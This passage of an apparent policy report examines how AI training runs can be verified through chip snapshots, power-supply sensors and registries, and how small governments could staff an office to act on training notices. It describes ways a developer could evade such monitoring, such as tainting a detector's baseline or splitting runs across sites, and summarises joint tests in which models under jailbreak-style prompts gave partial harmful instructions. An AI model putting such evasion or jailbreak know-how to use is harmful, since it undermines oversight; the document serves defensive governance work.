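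Employees may know about a false report before any auditor does. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work the most readily available forms of verification, because they don't depend on new devices. Their effectiveness is unclear and depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. An office in Accra could receive a tip from an engineer in California but do little to protect her from dismissal. She would be safer going to an American body, which could then warn others.

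### Snapshots, transcripts and re-runs

For stronger proof, a verifier needs evidence from the chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the scheme that much of the later work builds on. It has five steps:

1. From time to time, each chip's built-in software saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
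3. Inspectors choose chips at random and ask for the transcript that matches each snapshot.
4. The developer and the inspectors check that training from the transcript would really have produced the snapshot.
5. Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can keep an unrecorded cluster out of the inspectors' sample.

The inspectors could work without seeing the developer's secrets by using hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from a file and that change if anybody alters the file. A snapshot with no matching transcript would suggest an undeclared training run.

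The random sample can be fairly small. If 1% of the 100,000 chips had worked on an undeclared run, an inspection of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

This assumes that the snapshots are genuine and still exist. Shavit describes the scheme as a high-level design with unsolved problems. By 2023, companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features.

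Repeating part of the training is also difficult to arrange, because the verifier needs the developer's code and data, and a computer that both sides trust not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". The UN board's brief suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. This would let a poor country share a centre that it could hardly build alone.

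Scher and Thiergart also discuss a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip, save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. If somebody tampered with the processor, its enclosure could destroy the chip. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A simpler option is to connect chips in small groups, perhaps of 128, with fast links inside each group and only slow links to the outside. Each group could still be used to answer customers' questions but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run.

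Confidential computing, which is already built into the newest chips, lets two parties run a program that both have read on data that neither reveals to the other. A testing body could use it to measure a model's hacking skills without seeing the model. According to the UN board's brief, it probably isn't secure against every government. More ambitious verification hardware for use between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale by the brief's most optimistic estimate, while the most pessimistic experts think it is impossible.

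### A sensor on one chip's power supply

Some of the 2026 research has produced physical prototypes. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the current patterns of the declared work, in this case answering prompts and sitting idle, and raised an alarm when the current differed from them. The program did not need any examples of forbidden training.

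The program caught all 188 scored episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among declared work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is good for one chip, but at the same rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so the verifier would have to monitor a sample of the chips or find a way to combine their signals. The test model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters.

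The program learns from a recording of declared work, and that recording is the method's weak point. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the program raised an almost continuous alarm whenever the chip was idle, so the verifier would have noticed the error. A dishonest recording would be harder to notice. Adding only 90 seconds of training to the part that sets the alarm level made one kind of hidden training undetectable and caused no extra false alarms. The method therefore works only if the verifier can control the chip for a while and be sure the recording contains only declared work.

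Kimpson describes two other prototypes from 2026, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, which learned from labelled examples to recognise training and were about 97% and 98% accurate. The detection rate for some disguised training fell as low as 43%, although a second test by Gargiulo and Kulp brought theirs back to at least 98%. None of these prototypes is close to being usable by a small office.

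| Method | Stage of development | Main cost | Could a small office run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency arithmetic | In use | A few hours of work | Yes, if it has the exact figures |
| Satellite images | In use, reliable above about 10 MW | Images and analysts, but public catalogues exist | Yes for looking up a site, no for a search |
| Electricity records | Exist | The utility's cooperation | Only for a site in its own country |
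| Meter that detects training | Simulated data only | A meter at each site, and analysts | No, though a host could insist on the meter |
| Chip registry | Proposal, but inspections could start now | Inspectors, cameras and access | No, but it could consult one |
| Compute providers' records | Data exist, sorting methods need work | Analysis and legal safeguards | No, but it could use a signed answer |
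| Audits and interviews | Possible now | Skilled staff and access | No, but it could read the findings |
| Snapshots and transcripts | Design | New chip software, storage and re-runs | No |
| Neutral data centre | Proposal | A guarded building full of chips | No |
| Sensor on a chip's power supply | Prototype on one chip | Sensors and control of the chip while recording | No |
| Security features in chips | Partly available | Disputed, from tens of millions of dollars upward | No |

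### The run that nobody reported

A developer could hide a training run in a known data centre. The invented cluster had 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. If the company declares 9 × 10^25 FLOP, that accounts for about 62 million chip-hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million, so the remaining 154 million would be enough for two undeclared runs above the American threshold. Scher and Thiergart propose that each data centre keep a register of its chips' work and show that too few unexplained hours remain for a violation. This should be possible at a cooperative site, though any imperfect method of classifying jobs will leave some hours in doubt.

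A data centre that nobody knows about is much harder to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would remain untraced even after further work on their ownership, enough in principle for ten clusters like the invented one. They think a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide, but that nobody could rule one out with full confidence. Many of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that have no reason to publicise their purchases.

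A developer could also spread a run across many smaller sites. If the company in the example used 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, every site would draw about 7.5 MW, too little for satellite images to identify it reliably. Techniques for training across many sites are improving, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings.

A small office can check for missing reports itself. When a developer releases a new model, an official can check whether she received a report on its training. A company that wants to sell a model can't conceal it indefinitely, so a missing report will become obvious, but too late for the warning to be useful. This check fails for models that a company uses only internally, like the one behind the Medicare breach in Australia.

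She can keep a similar record of the company's forecasts. Chip counts and electricity bills can't confirm a forecast that a model will probably find unknown flaws in software, and the UN board's brief says that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their models. But independent testers may publish results after the release, which she can compare with the forecast. If the company predicted modest hacking skills three times and the testers found strong skills each time, she should give less weight to its fourth prediction. There are only a few frontier runs a year, so she might need several years to build a useful record.

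### What would make another body's verification credible

A small office can run few of these checks itself, so it will usually need a delegated verifier, a body that examines the evidence on its behalf and reports the result. This could be a university laboratory, an auditing firm or an AI safety institute. The verifier might be incompetent or biased, and it is risky for everybody to rely on one assessor, as foreign regulators did when they accepted the 737 MAX.

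The choice of verifier should be shared. If the developer alone chooses and pays the verifier, the verifier has a reason to please it. If the home government alone does so, the verifier may avoid findings that embarrass that country's industry. A group of receiving governments could choose the verifier jointly with the home government and pay it from a common fund. Each side could reject a candidate, but neither could dismiss the verifier during an investigation.

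The developer also has to trust the verifier's equipment, or it will refuse access. The Open Skies Treaty addressed a similar worry about surveillance flights. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, the observed country could inspect the other side's aircraft before the flight or supply its own. A developer could likewise inspect a power meter before the verifier sealed and installed it. Bucknall and colleagues also cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification methods during the Cold War. Developing methods together could give both sides confidence in the tools before they had to accept an unwelcome result.

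Publishing the methods would let specialists anywhere, including at a university in a receiving country, check them for errors. It would also help an operator who wants to cheat, because a detailed manual would make it easier to adjust a disguise to suit the detector. Kimpson did not test the prototype against an operator who does this. A reasonable compromise is to publish the methods and their error rates but keep secret which chips the verifier will inspect and when.

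Spot checks would show whether the verifier follows its own methods. Suppose it botches one check in ten. If another laboratory repeats ten checks chosen at random, it has about a 65% chance of finding at least one bad one:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

Receiving governments could also test the verifier by planting errors, such as sending it a fictional training report in which the cluster uses 100 GWh instead of 324, to see whether it notices. Kimpson similarly gave the program work that was known to be training and checked that it raised an alarm. This test exposed the fault in one broken version of the program. It would have missed the fault in another, which still recognised ordinary training but not training hidden among other work, so the planted errors should include some subtle ones.

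Finally, receiving governments need the right to question the verifier and get answers in plain language while the run is still under way. The official in Ghana might ask who supplied the chip count, whether anyone had independently confirmed it, and what the cluster did on the other 64 days. For each item in the training report, the verifier should say whether it checked the item itself, accepted someone's word for it, or could not check it. It should also state the largest undeclared run it could have missed.

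## What help would a government need to use the information?

A verified training report improves safety only if an official acts on it. Suppose that in mid-March the cybersecurity agency in Accra receives the notice about the invented run, with its late-May finishing date and warning about software flaws. Someone has to receive the notice, interpret it, work out what it means for Ghana, brief a decision-maker and send the company questions. Only interpreting the notice and asking good questions require much knowledge of AI.

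### From the mailbox to the minister

The agency needs a duty officer who watches a secure mailbox, knows what Ghana has promised to keep confidential, and can confirm that a message is genuine. Criminals could send a fake notice urging ministries to install malware disguised as a patch, so the officer should call the company on a number she already has. Without a duty officer, the notice may sit unread, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did, or someone may forward it widely within the government.

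The government also needs someone who knows how developers train and test models. This person would explain to colleagues that the line about software flaws is a forecast, that the compute range adds little to that forecast, and that the limits on internet access apply during training and may not apply after release. Officials without this knowledge could mistake a large FLOP figure for a danger rating, or adopt the company's view of the risk.

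To work out what the notice means for Ghana, someone has to know which ministries run the mail server, which version they use and who maintains it. A foreign expert is unlikely to know this. An agency without an up-to-date list could understand the notice and still not know whom to call.

A minister needs about one page on what might happen, by when, what the preparations would cost, and how much of that money would be wasted if the forecast is wrong. Whoever writes it also has to know who can order a website offline, which isn't always obvious. Kenya has a Standing Cabinet Committee on AI to coordinate policy across departments, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. The consultancy EY (2026) reports that a bill would add an AI Commissioner. If the briefing goes to a body that only makes policy, servers may stay unpatched while the briefing waits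 to be discussed.

Governments seem to find it easier to create institutions than to build working procedures. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written largely by people from Chinese institutions, assessed 24 countries using public information. Most were relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in evaluation and verification. At most seven countries (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

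Finally, somebody has to keep asking questions until the model is released and the outside testers report in late July. Otherwise, the agency will still be relying in July on an answer of "probably" from March. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security advises evaluators with few resources to start with the decision their work will inform and the results that would change the next step. That advice suits this job well. "Has the model found a flaw in this mail server?" is a question that could change what the agency does next, while "How many parameters does it have?" probably isn't.

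### Courses, visitors, software and a desk to call

A short course is probably the cheapest way to teach officials the vocabulary. Public briefings can also teach some of it. In September 2026, policymakers and academics met at a Kenyan university to hear the main findings of the latest International AI Safety Report (Kimaiyo, 2026, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*). An official who takes a course in January may have forgotten most of it when her first notice arrives in October, so the course should include a rehearsal with an invented notice, which the office should repeat every few months.

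A seconded expert can teach officials using real cases, as the visiting tax auditors do. There may be only a few notices a year, so the expert would also need other work. She could help compile the list of government software or test the chatbots that ministries are about to buy. The sending government or a donor would have to pay her, since a poor ministry could rarely match her usual salary.

Inspect, the British institute's free, open-source tool, helps with testing. It divides a test into a set of prompts, a procedure for giving them to the model, and a method of scoring the answers. A Ghanaian office could use it to check whether a chatbot refuses to help with fraud in Twi, a widely spoken Ghanaian language. But the office would need access to the model, which it would not have on the day a training report arrived.

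Someone also has to write the prompts in Twi. Dias gives an example from India in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI. Evaluators there adapted a well-known test of bias that did not cover caste. Before they could run an experiment, they removed or rewrote unsuitable questions and hired people to check that the rest were relevant. They then translated the questions into seven languages, had translators verify the results, and devised new measures of bias.

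In the first weeks after a notice, an analysis desk would be more useful than testing software. The desk would be a small team, independent of the developers, that answers officials' questions in plain language. Suppose ten analysts serve 50 governments, each of which asks four questions about each of ten reports a year. That makes 2,000 questions, or about one per analyst per working day. But the questions would arrive together, and if all 50 governments asked about a report in the same week, each analyst would have to answer four a day. This is manageable if the desk circulates its answers, because many governments would ask the same thing.

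At $150,000 per analyst, the desk would cost each government $30,000 a year, less than most would pay to employ their own specialist. These figures are guesses, and it is also uncertain how well any of this help would work for training reports.

### Three rounds of joint testing

The network of AI safety institutes has tried something more ambitious by having its members test models together. The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first exercise in November 2024, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls a proof of concept. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. It did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan also helped write the proposal for tiers of membership in the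 network.)

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards hold in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model scored the answers automatically, then people who knew each language judged the answers themselves and checked the model's scores.

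On average, 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against attempts to trick the model. In Swahili and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions, and the automatic judge often missed this.

The gap between the two models in Swahili reached 31 percentage points. A Kenyan hospital choosing between them would have wanted to know which was safer, but Vij and colleagues do not say which model got which scores. Withholding this may have made it easier to focus on methods, the main purpose of the exercise, but it denied purchasers the finding they could most easily have used.

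The third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two unnamed models that worked in nine languages with simulated tools, such as an email account. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Britain led the cybersecurity tests, which only three members ran, including the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

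In the fraud and leak tests, one agent passed about 46% of its tasks and the other about 23%. These figures are easy to misread. An agent failed if it carried out even part of a harmful request, but it could also fail by refusing a harmless one or using a tool badly. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. The sample was also small, with 156 tasks per language for each model. Even if the tasks were a random sample, a score of 46% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way:

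1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.08

The two models used as automatic judges disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and tended to be too lenient. They classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili for most kinds of task. A government whose people speak these languages should therefore be wary of a safety score that no speaker of the language has checked.

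### Did the exercises leave anything behind?

Kenya did more of the work in the third exercise than in the second. In the second, its staff judged the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and helped to analyse the cybersecurity results. But Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model in either exercise. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own system and led the scoring and analysis.

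Money does not fully explain this, because Canada has no documented model runs either. Both countries may have chosen to specialise in other work. Adan and colleagues class both of Kenya's contributions as "extractive collaboration", in which one side supplies labour or data and the other controls the resources. The label seems a little harsh for a team that designed tests and received credit as co-authors, but Adan and colleagues are right that helping with a test is different from being able to run the next one.

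Kenya would not need anyone's permission to repeat much of the second exercise. Singapore put the prompts and scoring measures on Moonshot, its open-source testing tool, and anyone can download the two models. A Kenyan team would need chips, but perhaps only a few. Many of the 20 assurance practitioners whom Dias interviewed called the lack of computing power a major obstacle. However, Adan and colleagues describe a Ugandan study of speech recognition that used only about 20 hours of high-end chip time, and a study of ultrasound scans from five African countries that ran on one consumer graphics card, though scientists in Spain did the analysis for the ultrasound study.

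A small share of the computing power that donors already provide could therefore support useful public testing. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) announced 1.5 million chip-hours for 130 African innovators, mostly in companies and start-ups. Setting aside 1% for public testing would provide 15,000 hours. Those hours would help most if someone also paid the staff who used them, since chip time is little use to an office with nobody to design a test. Kenya's institute already has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, according to Adan and colleagues, but no documented computing power of its own.

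The exercises only indirectly prepare a government to receive training reports. They teach staff to test a finished model, while the urgent task is to understand a warning about a model still in training. But staff who have spent a week judging an agent's behaviour will probably ask much better questions about a developer's test results.

### Pooling in Africa and Southeast Asia

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes an African AI Safety Institute, policy centred on human rights, public education, a yearly forum at African Union level, and an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. Only 26.8% of the states measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Africa does have computer incident response teams, so a regional institute could send warnings to people who already handle cyberattacks.

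Segun and colleagues also wrote that no African country hosted a dedicated institute, but Adan and colleagues treat Kenya as having one. Two people worked on both papers, so the difference may reflect a change since 2025 or a looser definition. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues were still asking international bodies to support lasting evaluation institutions in Africa, so the continental institute is probably still only a proposal.

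The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is planning an AI Safety Network, which could start from a stronger position because Singapore led or co-led all three joint exercises and has its own testing system. However, Singapore could end up running every test while its neighbours only translate the prompts. The members could avoid this by taking turns to lead and by giving each country direct access to the models.

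A regional body that handled notices for all its members would know much less about each country's computers, so every member would still need somebody at home to act on the body's advice. Priorities also differ. Dias names fraud by criminal groups as one of the most prevalent AI risks in Southeast Asia, while Pacific island states worry particularly about the environment. A regional body also couldn't test every language, since Southeast Asia has about 1,200 and Africa at least 1,500. It would have to start with the ones public services use most.

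### Dependence, departures and tied aid

Officials who learn to read a notice from the company that wrote it will tend to see only the risks the company sees. Training from an independent desk reduces this problem, though officials could come to depend on the desk. They should write down their own reading of each notice before anybody briefs them, then ask about every difference between that reading and the briefing. For joint tests, Adan and colleagues propose that each participant lead the work on at least one category of harm, including deciding how to score it. In Kenya's case, this might have put a Swahili speaker in charge of checking the automatic judge before the exercise began.

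Staff who learn to interpret training reports become attractive to banks and AI companies. Suppose an office has one AI analyst, with a 25% chance of leaving in any year. A second analyst with the same independent chance would reduce the risk of losing both in one year to about 6%:

0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06

Few poor ministries can afford a spare specialist, so the second person could be a cyber analyst who has learned the basics. Some governments make staff repay the cost of training if they leave early, but this can discourage good applicants. An agreement with a university may work better, because a lecturer can help for a few days a month and the government can still consult a former official who moves there. Even richer governments use outsiders. Australia drew on experts from a national research agency and organisations such as Gradient Institute for the third exercise, according to its Department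 of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

Help can also come from a company with a product to sell. A cloud company might offer a ministry free computing and then end the offer once the ministry's systems depend on it. Adan and colleagues found that none of the access programmes used by the African evaluation projects they examined offered long-term access that renewed automatically. The commercial programmes did not disclose their rules on what researchers may publish. One of the projects, a set of tests in six African languages, used free credits from OpenAI to examine OpenAI's own models, and several co-authors worked for the company.

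The team published its results, and there is no sign that OpenAI interfered. But a ministry that relies on such credits may hesitate to criticise the company that supplies them. Donors should pay for access through a common fund, under written terms that last several years and allow the ministry to publish. The ministry should also choose tools that work with several companies' models, and donors should never require it to buy the product it is testing.

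### An invented office of five

The office below is an illustration, and so are its costs. It sits inside a national computer emergency response team.

| Post | Main job | Who covers during absences |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Briefs ministers and agrees in advance who can take systems offline | Lawyer |
| Duty officer | Watches the mailbox, confirms senders and keeps the confidential files | Cyber analyst |
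| AI analyst | Interprets notices, questions developers and runs tests after release | Cyber analyst, with a university adviser |
| Cyber analyst | Keeps the list of government software and calls the people who maintain it | Duty officer |
| Lawyer | Negotiates confidentiality terms and deals with the regional body | Head |

If each post cost $40,000 a year and the office spent another $100,000 on secure equipment, travel and access to models, the total would be $300,000 a year. For comparison, Kenya's five-year AI strategy needs 152 billion shillings, or about $1.2 billion, according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. Running the office for five years would cost about 0.1% of that. German, European, Canadian and British partners helped Kenya develop the strategy, so donors have at least shown interest in this kind of work.

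In the invented example, the office could confirm who sent the notice about the training run on the first day and have a draft for the minister by the end of the week. In April, the cyber analyst would find the ministries with the most exposed mail servers while the AI analyst asked the developer about its latest tests. By late May, the worst of these servers should have patches, and their administrators should know whom to call at night.

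After the release, the office could test the model in one or two local languages. If a person needed ten minutes to judge each task, a test as long as the third joint exercise would take about 26 hours for one model in one language. That is most of a working week, so the office would have to choose carefully which models to test.

An office of five people could not check the chip count or inspect the data centre, and it would rely on others to judge a warning about biological weapons. It also could not keep someone on duty around the clock by itself, because that would take 168 of the 200 hours its staff work in a week, so the response team's night staff would have to answer its telephone. A serious cyberattack elsewhere in the country could take up everyone's time just as a notice arrived. If the software's maker had no fix ready, the office could only advise ministries to disconnect the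 server, and a minister might refuse.
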